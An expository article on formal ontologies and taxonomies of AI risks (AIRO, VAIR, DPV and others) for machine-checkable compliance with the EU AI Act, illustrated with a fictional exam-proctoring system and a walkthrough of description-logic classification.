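# Formal ontologies of AI harms and controls for machine-checkable compliance

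## What machine-checkable compliance requires

In machine-checkable compliance, a program uses formal descriptions of a product and the rules for it to determine whether the product complies. For artificial intelligence (AI), much of the work concerns the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires the makers of certain AI systems to manage the systems' risks and document how they do so. Companies usually write this documentation as prose, which a person has to read. Researchers have proposed recording the same information as a network of facts, in a vocabulary whose terms have logical definitions. How much of the checking a program can then do depends on how precisely the network connects a hazard to the measures against it and the relevant clause of law.

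The main argument for the formal version is that documentation goes out of date. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) points out that a provider (the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name) must keep the file current, often depends on suppliers for information about data and models, and has little guidance on which changes call for a reassessment. The law changes too. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) counts seven versions of the Act between April 2021 and July 2024, and an amendment followed in July 2026. When a provider swaps one model for another, every test result from the old model becomes doubtful. A program can find those results by following recorded links from the model, whereas someone using a folder of reports has to remember where they are.

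### An exam-proctoring tool

Both papers use an imaginary product, Proctify, as an example. A webcam films a student during an online exam. Software extracts the student's head position, gaze direction and facial landmark locations, and passes them to a model the provider has trained to recognise suspicious behaviour, such as looking away from the screen or leaving the room. If the model detects any, a human instructor sees an alarm on screen and decides what to do.

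The 2024 account by Golpayegani and colleagues lists several risks. Proctify may be less accurate for students with darker skin, raise more false alarms for students who wear glasses, and produce more false alarms and misses for students whose illness or disability affects their facial behaviour. Instructors may also come to trust its alarms too much. These problems would affect students' mental health, careers, and rights to dignity and non-discrimination.

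In risk management, a hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a set of training videos with few dark-skinned faces. Harm is the damaging effect itself, here a false accusation of cheating against a student. A control is a measure that detects, reduces or removes a risk, its source or its effects. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

One of Proctify's controls is bias testing, which compares the system's error rates across groups of students. Bias testing only detects a gap in accuracy, and someone must change the data or the model to fix it. The provider in the example also diversifies its dataset, assigns expert human proctors and writes a protocol for alarms.

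### Facts, vocabulary, rules and a procedure

To judge whether Proctify complies, a checker needs facts about the system, formal rules, a vocabulary shared by the facts and the rules, and a procedure for applying the rules to the facts.

The usual way to record the facts is as triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. The listing for Proctify published by Golpayegani and colleagues in 2026 contains these three, set out here one to a line:

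```
ex:proctify  airo:hasPurpose      vair:DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest
ex:proctify  airo:hasRisk         ex:inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin
ex:proctify  airo:hasRiskControl  ex:bias_testing
```

A collection of such triples is a knowledge graph. The prefixes show where each name comes from. Names with `ex:` belong to this example. The relations come from AIRO, an ontology of AI systems and their risks, and the purpose comes from its companion vocabulary, VAIR.

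The origin of a name matters because a rule-checking program does not use the English words in it. `ex:inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin` could just as well be `ex:r17`. The program relies on the other triples that mention the name, which record that it is a risk, whom it affects and what harm it can lead to. Someone who writes a rule about exam monitoring can refer to the shared VAIR term for that purpose, and the rule will then work for any product whose provider used the same term. Private names do not allow this reuse, and they can also mislead human readers. The Proctify listing gives the system the capability `ex:facial_recognition`, although the description says that Proctify analyses faces and never identifies anyone. If an engineer later replaced that name with a shared term for biometric identification, rules meant for a different kind of product would apply to Proctify.

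The simplest shared vocabulary is a taxonomy, a list of categories arranged from general to specific. VAIR, for instance, places students among the kinds of people an AI system may be used on. An ontology adds logical definitions of the categories and relations between them. It might define an exam-monitoring system as any AI system whose purpose is to detect prohibited behaviour during a test and whose subjects are students. A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from such definitions and a set of facts. From this definition and the triples for Proctify, it would infer that Proctify is an exam-monitoring system, even though nobody had entered that.

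Rules can also be written as constraints on the data, such as shapes in SHACL, a standard language from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A shape might require every AI system in a graph to have at least one risk control. A program called a validator then checks the graph against the shape and lists every system that violates it. If Proctify's record included no control, the validator would report a failure, whereas a reasoner would treat the existence of a control as unknown.

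The usefulness of such a rule depends on small choices in the data. In the published listing, the darker-skin risk and the bias testing are both attached to Proctify itself, and no triple there connects them. A shape that required only some risk and some control would therefore accept a product with the darker-skin risk even if its only control were a password policy. To show that someone has addressed this particular risk, the graph needs a link from the control to the risk, and the rule has to require that link.

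The meaning of a compliance result depends on the checking procedure. Someone has to choose which rules to run, which version of the law they represent, and how to handle missing facts. A report of "no violations" means that the data broke none of the chosen rules, so the report is informative only if those rules are adequate.

In their 2024 paper, Golpayegani and colleagues suggest several uses for a graph like this, including a query that verifies whether a provider has recorded measures against possible discrimination. They also write that its grounding in formal logic helps to ensure that the information is complete, correct and verifiable. That seems right for completeness, but it holds for correctness only in a limited sense, because logic can expose two records that contradict each other but cannot reveal that nobody ever ran the bias tests. For example, the Proctify listing contains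 a triple stating that the system complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. A query that returns this triple retrieves what someone entered but does not check whether the system complies.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act sets duties for uses of AI according to their risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans nine practices as unacceptable, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. High-risk uses are legal, but the provider must meet a set of requirements before selling the system.

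A system can be high-risk because it is a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is named in Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight sensitive areas. The Commission must review Annex III every year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Point 3(d) of Annex III covers AI for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests", so Golpayegani and colleagues call Proctify potentially high-risk.

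A system that matches a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act is only potentially high-risk. Under Article 6, it is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

Classification also starts from a statement by the provider. Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the first step is to establish whether the product is an AI system, and the second is to establish what purpose the provider has specified for it. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, that purpose includes what the provider writes in sales material as well as in the technical file. So the `hasPurpose` triple could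 match the technical file and still be wrong if the sales material describes a different purpose.

Proctify might also count as an emotion recognition system, which the Act defines as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which can include facial images. Proctify infers suspicious behaviour from a face. The triples in the listing are not enough to settle the legal questions of whether this amounts to inferring an intention to cheat and whether the ban on emotion recognition in education would then apply.

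Three provisions matter most for a provider whose system is high-risk:

- Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs through the whole life of the product. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopts measures against them, and tests the system. The risk that remains must be one that is "judged to be acceptable".
- Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The file must contain at least the items in Annex IV, and it must also demonstrate that the system complies.
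- Article 40 concerns harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write to fill in the detail of a law. A system that conforms to such a standard enjoys a presumption of conformity with the Act, once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard and only as far as the standard covers the requirement in question.

Most of this does not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. It cites delays in standards and national arrangements as reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and exclude the separate rules for general-purpose models.

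| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibition of AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

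A company selling Proctify in December 2026 would already have to comply with the prohibitions, but Articles 9 and 11 would not apply to it for another year.

### Complete, within limits, or lawful

"The system passed the compliance check" can mean at least three things: that a document is complete, that the recorded evidence meets a stated constraint, or that the system satisfies the law. These take different amounts of judgement to establish, and one can be true when another is not.

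Completeness is the easiest to automate. Annex IV requires, among other things, the degree of accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends to use the system, signed and dated test reports, and a detailed description of the risk management system. A set of shapes can require a record for each item. Proctify's file would pass even if its signed test report showed terrible results, because the shape checks only that the report exists. A person still has to decide which items Proctify owes before a program can check for them, because Annex IV applies "as applicable to the relevant AI system" and several of its items add "where relevant". Small companies may also use a simplified form, which would need its own shapes.

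Testing evidence against a constraint goes further because the program also checks the record's contents. Suppose the provider decides in advance that no skin-tone group may have a false-alarm rate more than two percentage points above the rate for all students. The tests then show 4 percent for all students and 9 percent for those with the darkest skin. The five-point gap exceeds the limit, so the program reports a failure without anyone having to interpret the law.

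The difficulty is that the provider chose the two-point threshold itself. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but it sets no number. If the provider had written ten points into its plan, the same results would have passed. Annex IV requires a description of why the chosen metrics are appropriate, but a person has to assess that argument. The program also doesn't check whether the 9 percent is reliable. It would do the same subtraction even if the test had included only a dozen dark-skinned students.

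The graph also has to contain the right measurement. Proctify's published listing refers to precision (the share of alarms that are correct), recall (the share of suspicious behaviour that the system catches), and a score that combines them. The listing does not break these figures down by skin tone, so a program with only those triples could not test the risk that the listing names.

A verdict that Proctify satisfies the law needs all of this, and someone must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable and that the measures against it are "appropriate and targeted", in the words of Article 9. Under Article 11, the file must contain the Annex IV items and must also demonstrate that the system meets the requirements, so a provider can fill in every field and still breach the article.

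Harmonised standards are the most promising way to connect a numerical test to a legal conclusion. If such a standard set a maximum gap in error rates between groups, a program's finding that Proctify was within the limit would carry legal weight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is drafting standards for the Act. Golpayegani and colleagues used international standards in their 2026 paper because the European ones were not yet available.

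Those substitutes don't have the same legal effect. The Proctify listing has a triple stating that the system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Golpayegani and colleagues reported in 2024 that an analysis by the Commission's research centre found that standard, and the related ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, insufficient for the Act's risk management requirements. ISO/IEC 23894, for example, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, without reference to harm to individuals. So the triple may be true and still give Proctify no presumption of conformity. Conforming to a suitable harmonised standard could give it one, within the standard's scope, and the burden of proof would shift to the public authorities.

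## Existing ontologies and taxonomies of AI risks

Golpayegani and colleagues began AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They found no other ontology that covers the risks of AI as a whole. FIDES covers accountability for machine-learning models, Doc-BiasO covers bias in data and workflows, and TAIR maps the Act's requirements to standards. The Artificial Intelligence Ontology has 444 concepts but lacks relations to connect them, so it works more like a taxonomy. There are dozens of taxonomies of AI risks, and most of them exist only as text in research papers.

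### The two halves of AIRO

One half of AIRO describes a particular use of an AI system, and the other describes risk. The half about use has classes for the system's purpose, the sector and place of use, the people who interact with the system (AI users) and the people it affects (AI subjects). In Proctify's case, the instructor is an AI user and the student is an AI subject. Other classes cover the system's techniques, capabilities and components, and the organisations that develop, provide and deploy it.

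A single relation, `hasRisk`, joins the two halves and can start from either the whole system or one component. Proctify's provider could therefore attach the risk involving darker skin to the model that detects suspicious behaviour, and a query could retrieve that risk when an engineer replaces the model.

The half about risk forms a chain in which a risk source gives rise to a risk, the risk has a consequence, and the consequence has an impact. The table applies this chain to the darker-skin problem and shows one way to attach the provider's four controls.

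| Link in the chain | Meaning in AIRO | Proctify example | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination; hazards and threats are two types | Few dark-skinned faces in the training videos | Diversifying the dataset |
| Risk | A state of uncertainty with the potential to cause harm | The model may be less accurate for darker skin | Bias testing |
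| Consequence | The direct outcome of the risk | False alarms | Expert human proctors |
| Impact | The outcome of a consequence for people, groups, society or the environment | A false accusation of cheating | Protocol for handling alarms |

In ISO 31073, the international vocabulary of risk management, a control is a measure that maintains or modifies a risk. AIRO's definition is wider because a control can apply to any link in the chain. A rule could therefore require at least one control on the source of every risk. Proctify would fail this rule if its provider only tested for bias and never changed the data. AIRO provides the vocabulary for such a rule but does not require providers to record the links, and the short Proctify listing omits them.

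AIRO is small, with 56 classes, 61 object properties (relations between two things) and three data properties (relations between a thing and a value, such as a date). Ten of the classes, nine of the object properties and all three data properties come from existing vocabularies. Proctify's accuracy measurements, for example, use relations from the Data Quality Vocabulary. Golpayegani and colleagues also recorded the source document for each definition. Eight concepts come from ISO 31073 and five from Article 3 of the Act. If an amendment changed the Act's definition of a provider, a maintainer could use that record to find the affected class.

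### Why AIRO has its own definition of risk

ISO 31073 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Under this definition, a false alarm would matter to Proctify's provider because the company might lose a contract. The Commission's research centre criticised this focus on the organisation.

AIRO addresses that criticism by separating consequence from impact. A consequence is still a direct outcome that affects objectives, as in ISO, whether or not it involves anyone outside the organisation. The effect on the student belongs to a separate class, impact. If a provider recorded only the lost contract, the impact would be left empty, and a constraint could detect the gap.

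The boundary between consequence and impact is less clear than the definitions suggest, because the two classes differ both in how direct the outcome is and in whom it affects. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the injury is both a direct outcome and an effect on a person. One modeller might resolve this by recording the collision as the consequence and the injury as the impact, while another might record the injury as the consequence and the pedestrian's lost income as the impact. A rule that checks for injuries in only one class would then miss one of the two records.

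AIRO also departs from the Act's definition of risk, which combines probability and severity. In AIRO, a risk is a state of uncertainty about a system that could cause harm, and its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity are recorded separately. A provider can therefore enter the darker-skin risk, link it to the training videos and assign someone to test it before anyone has estimated a probability. The drawback is that a record can count as a risk in AIRO without a probability or a severity, so a checker that needs them has to require them separately.

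### VAIR and its uneven coverage

AIRO provides a class for purposes but no list of them. Such lists are in its companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), which has 402 classes. Golpayegani and colleagues originally kept everything in one ontology, but split it because it had become hard to manage and reuse, and because each new draft of the Act changed the specific terms while the general concepts stayed much the same.

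VAIR contains 118 purposes and 44 risk sources, but only 20 risk controls, five impacts and four consequences. Together with seven areas of impact, the risk-related classes total 80, a fifth of the vocabulary. The imbalance arises because Golpayegani and colleagues chose the terms they needed for particular tasks, such as recognising the high-risk uses in Annex III and filling in the technical documentation. Annex III lists uses, so it yields many purposes, but the Act has no comparable list of harms or of measures against them. The researchers did not attempt an exhaustive taxonomy, which they thought would require agreement among many interested parties.

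The Proctify listing, for example, uses shared VAIR names for the deep-learning technique, the education sector, the exam-monitoring purpose and the student, but private names for the darker-skin risk and the bias testing. A provider can declare that a privately named measure belongs to one of VAIR's 20 kinds of control, and a rule could then refer to that kind. But the 20 kinds are too coarse to separate, say, a bias test by skin tone from one by disability, and the five impacts are even coarser. VAIR is therefore much better suited to deciding which legal category a product might fall into than to checking whether its provider has dealt with a specific harm.

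Some of the 118 purposes are also no longer in Annex III. Legislators removed these uses during the negotiations, but Golpayegani and colleagues kept the terms in VAIR to make it more comprehensive. A rule for high-risk systems therefore has to name the purposes in the current annex rather than treat every VAIR purpose as a sign of high risk.

### The merger into the Data Privacy Vocabulary

Golpayegani and colleagues offered AIRO and VAIR to the W3C community group that maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), partly because a vocabulary maintained by a few researchers may not survive the end of their funding. DPV was first designed to describe the use of personal data under the GDPR, and it already had concepts such as purpose, data and risk. Pandit, Esteves and colleagues (2024) explain in *Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV)* that version 2 extended the vocabulary's scope to any data or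 technology, including AI.

The group accepted the concepts through its usual process, in which a member proposes a term, experts in law or technology comment on it, and the group votes. It created one extension for the AI Act and another for AI technology, and added terms to its existing extensions for technology and risk. A company can now use one vocabulary to record both the legal basis for filming students under the GDPR and the purpose of the filming under the AI Act. Version 2.0 of DPV and its extensions had 2,394 concepts, including 1,017 added since version 1.0, and the group had removed 805 others. Because the vocabulary changes this much, a rule needs to refer to a fixed version, so the group gave each version its own web address starting with version 2.0.

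Golpayegani and colleagues regard acceptance by the group as an additional assessment of their work. The assessment was not independent, because Golpayegani and Pandit co-authored both AIRO and DPV. The group's procedure was also informal. According to Pandit and colleagues, its volunteers did not write down explicit requirements or test questions for the vocabulary, because keeping these documents up to date would have required too many resources.

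DPV comes in two forms. To explain why, Pandit and colleagues give the example of a company that records direct marketing as a purpose, later adds Campaign A as a specific form of it, and then adds Campaign B as part of Campaign A.

- The default form uses SKOS, a W3C standard for taxonomies and thesauri. Direct marketing and both campaigns are individual concepts, and a `broader` link connects each campaign to the more general concept above it. The company can add another level whenever it likes.
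- The other form uses OWL 2, the W3C's language for ontologies. Direct marketing is a class. If the company enters Campaign A as a member of that class, Campaign B cannot become a subclass of Campaign A, because Campaign A is not a class. The company has to restructure its records.

OWL 2 is harder to maintain than SKOS, but it supports formal reasoning. If one class is a subclass of another, a program can infer that every member of the narrower class also belongs to the wider one. A SKOS `broader` link doesn't support this inference, so applying a rule about direct marketing to narrower concepts requires a query that follows the links. VAIR combines the two approaches by declaring each term as both a SKOS concept and a class.

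Other researchers use DPV for privacy tasks. For example, *PrivDev* (2026) takes the types of personal data that a code scanner can detect and maps them to DPV. Version 2.3 of DPV has 235 classes of personal data. Researchers have been slower to adopt DPV's AI material. By July 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues had found only two studies that reused AIRO through DPV, and Pandit co-authored one of them.

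### What the main taxonomies sort on

AIRO's chain also helps compare taxonomies of AI risk, because different taxonomies classify risks by different parts of it. Some group risks by their source and others by whom they harm.

The largest collection of AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Repository (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, classified under two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy groups the risks into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains.

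The collection is a good guide to what a single framework may miss. On average, a framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and only 7 percent mention risks from several AI systems interacting. The collection is less useful as input for a rule, because it is a spreadsheet that keeps the wording and level of detail of its sources. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, complain that "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and a lack of diversity in development teams appear side by side as if they were the same sort of thing. In AIRO, biased data would be a risk source and a discriminatory outcome an impact, and a program could follow the path between them. Slattery and colleagues kept the sources' differences on purpose, to show how existing frameworks divide up the subject.

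IBM's AI Risk Atlas sorts risks by where they originate. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes four categories: input, inference (when a trained model is running), output, and non-technical. IBM has since added a category for AI agents. Each category has dimensions such as fairness or robustness. Hallucination, for example, is an output risk in the robustness dimension.

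The Atlas comes with Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools built around an ontology that reuses AIRO. The ontology is written in LinkML, a modelling language that can generate OWL and other formats. Its graph links risks to detectors, which are programs that run alongside an AI system and flag problems such as social bias, and to actions recommended in the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. Of the taxonomies compared here, this one comes closest to linking hazards to controls in a form that a program can query. The recommended actions are only things a company could do, so the company still has to add its own record of what it did.

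The AI harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies incidents by the harm involved. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, apply it to their cases. The taxonomy distinguishes tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. *Not My Voice!* (2024) lists its categories, which include physical health or safety, financial loss, damage to infrastructure or the natural environment, and violation of human rights. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the taxonomy suits incident reports that are short or incomplete, as they often are when the only source is a news story. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the database had a CSET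 classification.

The other scheme belongs to AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines nine types of harm and 69 specific harms within them, each with a short definition. An incident can have several harms, and an annotator marks each as actual or potential. The taxonomy leaves out causes and risks so that the general public can use it with any technology. A program therefore needs another source of information to link an AIAAIC harm to a control.

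The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) classifies problems in AI systems rather than harms to their victims. It sorts these problems by whether they concern security, ethics or performance and by the stage of development at which they arise. It also publishes a JSON schema that specifies the fields a record must have. Software can use the schema to reject a record with a missing field, but the schema does not define what the categories mean.

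The Eticas taxonomy has ten categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. It comes from a company that sells AI audits, an interest that Galdon Clavell and her co-authors disclose. They split a risk if auditors would need two different methods to assess it, and merge risks that auditors would always test together. The taxonomy also separates each risk from its mechanisms, the concrete ways it appears.

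The separation matters when grading a test. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the example of a language model leaking personal information. One mechanism is disclosure, where the model repeats personal data that someone entered earlier in the conversation. Another is memorisation, where it reproduces personal data from its training material. The auditors give disclosure the highest severity once it occurs in 60 percent of trials, but memorisation reaches that level at 30 percent because the person affected had no way of knowing about the exposure. A rate of 40 percent would therefore get the highest severity for memorisation but not for disclosure. In published results for an early version of GPT-4, disclosure rose from 0 percent to 51 and then 84 percent as the prompts included more examples of a model leaking data. Eticas graded the result E, the worst grade.

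Outsiders can reproduce that grade but not most others. Eticas publishes 32 of its 70 subcategories as SKOS and keeps its thresholds and most of its mechanisms private.

The table compares the schemes, with AIRO and VAIR in the last row. The formats run roughly from the least to the most formal.

| Scheme | Sorts mainly on | Form | What a program can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET, AIAAIC | Type of harm | Written definitions for annotators | Count and filter incidents that people have labelled |
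| MIT AI Risk Repository | Cause; domain of harm | Spreadsheet | Filter risks by category |
| AVID | Security, ethics or performance; stage of development | JSON schema | Check that a record has the right fields |
| Eticas | What can go wrong, divided by test method | SKOS | Follow the hierarchy and refer to stable identifiers |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas with Nexus | Where the risk originates | LinkML, convertible to OWL | Follow links from risks to detectors and actions |
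| AIRO with VAIR | Use of a system; links in the chain of risk | OWL 2, with SKOS in VAIR | Follow the chain and infer class membership |

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that no single taxonomy can serve every use, because developers think in terms of project stages while auditors think in terms of tests. This seems right, and it means the same event will keep appearing under different headings in different taxonomies.

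### One harm in three schemes

Suppose Proctify misreads the gaze of a dark-skinned student and raises an alarm. The instructor trusts the alarm, and the university fails the student for cheating.

In MIT's Domain Taxonomy, the harm fits most obviously under subdomain 1.3, unequal performance across groups, within the domain of discrimination and toxicity. It also fits subdomain 5.1, on overreliance, because the instructor relied too much on the alarm. The Causal Taxonomy is harder to apply. The harm was unintentional, but a coder could attribute it to the AI system that made the error or to the people who chose the training videos. The timing is just as debatable, since the provider collected the videos before deployment and the student was harmed after it.

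AIAAIC's taxonomy has no heading for unequal accuracy. An annotator would probably choose discrimination, under the type "human rights and civil liberties". Opportunity loss, under "financial and business", would also apply because its definition includes education. The annotator would then record one failed exam under two unrelated types of harm, neither of which refers to the model's error.

The Eticas entry is "disparate impact on protected groups", within the sub-group of outcome disparities, and the matching mechanism is a disparity in quality of service. This placement leads directly to a statistical test of outcomes by group, but it does not record what happened to the student. Eticas's own auditors also could not match the subcategory to just one category in MIT's taxonomy. They linked it to both 1.3 and 1.1 (unfair discrimination and misrepresentation) and marked both links as close,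 not exact.

All three placements are reasonable, since they describe a failure of the model, the damage to a person and a thing to test. Problems arise when a rule uses one scheme and the record uses another. A regulator searching for harms to human rights would find the AIAAIC record but miss a provider that had used only MIT's category. AIRO can reduce the problem because it accepts several of these labels at once. A provider could attach MIT's category to the risk and AIAAIC's two harms to the impact, and a program could then find the case under either taxonomy. However, someone who knows both taxonomies has to make both entries.

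### How AIRO has been evaluated

Golpayegani and colleagues first tested AIRO and VAIR with competency questions, which an ontology must be able to answer. Their questions concerned identifying high-risk systems, describing a system's intended purpose, documenting the system and its risks, and registering it in the EU database. To pass, the vocabulary needs a class or relation for each piece of information in the question. This is a useful check for omissions, but the team that built the ontology also wrote the questions, so any need the team overlooked would be absent from both.

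Two reasoners then tested the ontologies for contradictions, although some classes lack the disjointness statements (declarations that two classes share no members) that would expose certain errors. A scanner called OOPS! looked for common design mistakes. The team left some of its warnings unresolved, including one that some relations have no stated domain (the class of things a relation can start from). The team had omitted these domains deliberately so that people could use the relations flexibly. `hasRisk` has no domain, for example, so a reasoner can infer nothing about a thing from the fact that it has a risk. A second scanner, FOOPS!, which checks how ontologies are published rather than whether their definitions are good, gave both ontologies full marks for being findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

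The team also modelled Proctify and two real systems from the AIAAIC repository: Uber's identity check for drivers and VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of repeated domestic violence. AIRO could represent the main facts of all three. But the selection was favourable, because the team invented Proctify to demonstrate the ontologies and chose the real systems partly for their detailed documentation. The team also did the modelling itself. It describes the cases as illustrations and acknowledges that it did not test a comprehensive set of real uses.

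Reuse by other people is stronger evidence. Golpayegani and colleagues examined 63 works that cite their original AIRO paper and found that 22 reused the ontology. For VAIR, the figure was eight out of 58. IBM's researchers used AIRO in Risk Atlas Nexus, and others have used it for compliance checking, risk management and assessments of fundamental rights. "Reuse" here includes works that took concepts from AIRO without loading it into any software. The researchers excluded works by AIRO's first author but not those by her co-authors. None of the 63 works evaluated AIRO.

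To decide whether a system falls under Annex III, Golpayegani and colleagues describe it by its domain, purpose, capability, AI user and AI subject. This five-part format has spread more widely than the software from this research. A group at Nokia Bell Labs adopted it in a series of papers and, in one of them, checked it with AI practitioners and compliance experts. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) used it to describe 379 real applications that had led to news reports of incidents. The format can therefore describe very different products, but this does not show whether the descriptions lead to the correct legal category.

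The most important missing test is whether two people who model the same product separately produce matching graphs. Golpayegani and colleagues report no such experiment. The taxonomies have a similar gap. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users classify new risks in the same way, and as of 2024 Abercrombie and colleagues had tried their taxonomy only within their own working group. Differences between users could change the result of an automated compliance check. If one provider entered a false accusation as a consequence and a competitor with an identical product entered it as an impact, a rule requiring a control on every impact would apply to the accusation only in the competitor's file.

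## How description logic classifies an AI system

Once a provider has described a product in AIRO and VAIR, a reasoner can infer which legal categories it belongs to using description logic, a family of logics for defining classes. OWL 2 is, for the most part, one of these logics written in a form suited to the web.

### Classes, relations and individuals

A description logic has names for individuals, classes and relations. An individual is a single thing, such as Proctify. A class is a set of individuals, such as all AI systems. A relation links one individual to another. For example, `hasPurpose` links a system to the goal it is used for.

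Modellers use a few operators to define new classes from existing ones. The table gives each operator as a word and as the symbol logicians use.

| Expression | Symbol | Members of the resulting class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `A and B` | A ⊓ B | Everything that is in both A and B |
| `A or B` | A ⊔ B | Everything that is in A, in B or in both |
| `not A` | ¬A | Everything outside A |
| `R some A` | ∃R.A | Everything with at least one R link to a member of A |
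| `R only A` | ∀R.A | Everything whose R links, if it has any, all lead to members of A |
| `{a}` | {a} | The individual a and nothing else |

*A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) calls it a common error to forget that a class defined with `only` includes individuals with no links through the property in question. The class `hasRisk only ControlledRisk`, for instance, contains every system whose risks are all under control and every system that has no risks. A provider could therefore satisfy a rule based on this class by declaring that its product has no risks.

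An inclusion between classes, written A ⊑ B, means that every member of A is also a member of B. An equivalence, written A ≡ B, means that A and B have the same members. If a modeller writes only that every exam-monitoring system is used in education, a reasoner can infer the sector of any system already classified as an exam-monitoring system, but it cannot use the statement to infer that a new system is one. That inference requires an equivalence, or an inclusion stating that every system that meets certain conditions belongs to the category.

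### The three reasoning tasks

A set of statements in description logic usually describes the world incompletely, so many situations fit it. Logicians call each such situation a model. A conclusion follows from the statements only if it is true in every model.

Reasoners perform three basic tasks:

- **Subsumption** asks whether every member of one class must also belong to another. If one class contains AI systems used in education to monitor exams, and another contains AI systems used in education, the reasoner places the first below the second without anyone having entered that link.
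- **Consistency** asks whether the statements have any model at all. If they have none, every conclusion follows trivially, including both "Proctify complies" and "Proctify does not comply".
- **Instance checking** asks whether a particular individual must belong to a particular class. This is the task that assigns a product to a legal category.

Many reasoners turn subsumption into a consistency problem, as Krisnadhi and Hitzler explain in *Description Logics*. To test whether every A is a B, the reasoner adds an individual that is in A but not in B, then tries to build a model that contains it. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, no such individual can exist, so every A is a B.

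### Placing Proctify in Annex III

A simple definition of the exam-monitoring category in point 3(d) of Annex III needs only `and` and `some`:

```
ExamMonitoringSystem  equivalent to
    AISystem
    and (isAppliedWithinDomain some {Education})
    and (hasPurpose some {DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest})
```

The published Proctify listing contains three relevant facts, shown here without their prefixes:

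```
proctify  a                      AISystem
proctify  isAppliedWithinDomain  Education
proctify  hasPurpose             DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest
```

The `a` in the top line means "is a member of". From these facts, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Proctify is a member of `AISystem`, because the listing contains that fact.
2. Proctify has an `isAppliedWithinDomain` link to Education, so it belongs to `isAppliedWithinDomain some {Education}`.
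3. Proctify has a `hasPurpose` link to the detection of prohibited behaviour, so it belongs to the class in the last line of the definition.
4. Proctify belongs to all three classes, so it belongs to the class that `and` forms from them.
5. That class has the same members as `ExamMonitoringSystem`, so Proctify is an exam-monitoring system.

If the ontology also states that every exam-monitoring system is an `AnnexIIISystem`, the reasoner adds Proctify to that class too. Naming the class `HighRiskSystem` would be a mistake because description logic is monotonic, so adding facts never removes a conclusion. If a provider later showed that its product qualified for the Article 6 exemption, the reasoner would still classify the product as high-risk.

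The derivation depends heavily on one label. The listing gives Proctify two further purposes under private names, facial behaviour analysis and video analysis. If the provider kept only facial behaviour analysis and deleted the other purposes, step 3 would fail and the conclusion would no longer follow, even though the software had not changed. The remaining facts would also fit a situation in which Proctify only studies how students read a screen.

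The reasoner does not infer that Proctify is outside the category either, since the facts don't rule out that it monitors exams. The correct answer is "unknown". But a program that prints the members of `ExamMonitoringSystem` will leave Proctify out, and a reader could easily mistake that for a finding that Proctify is outside the category.

Changing a label does not change a system's legal classification so easily. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes draft Commission guidelines under which a disclaimer in the terms of service does not keep a general-purpose AI system out of the high-risk category if the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An official applying that test would read the contract and the instructions, whereas the reasoner has only the purposes someone entered.

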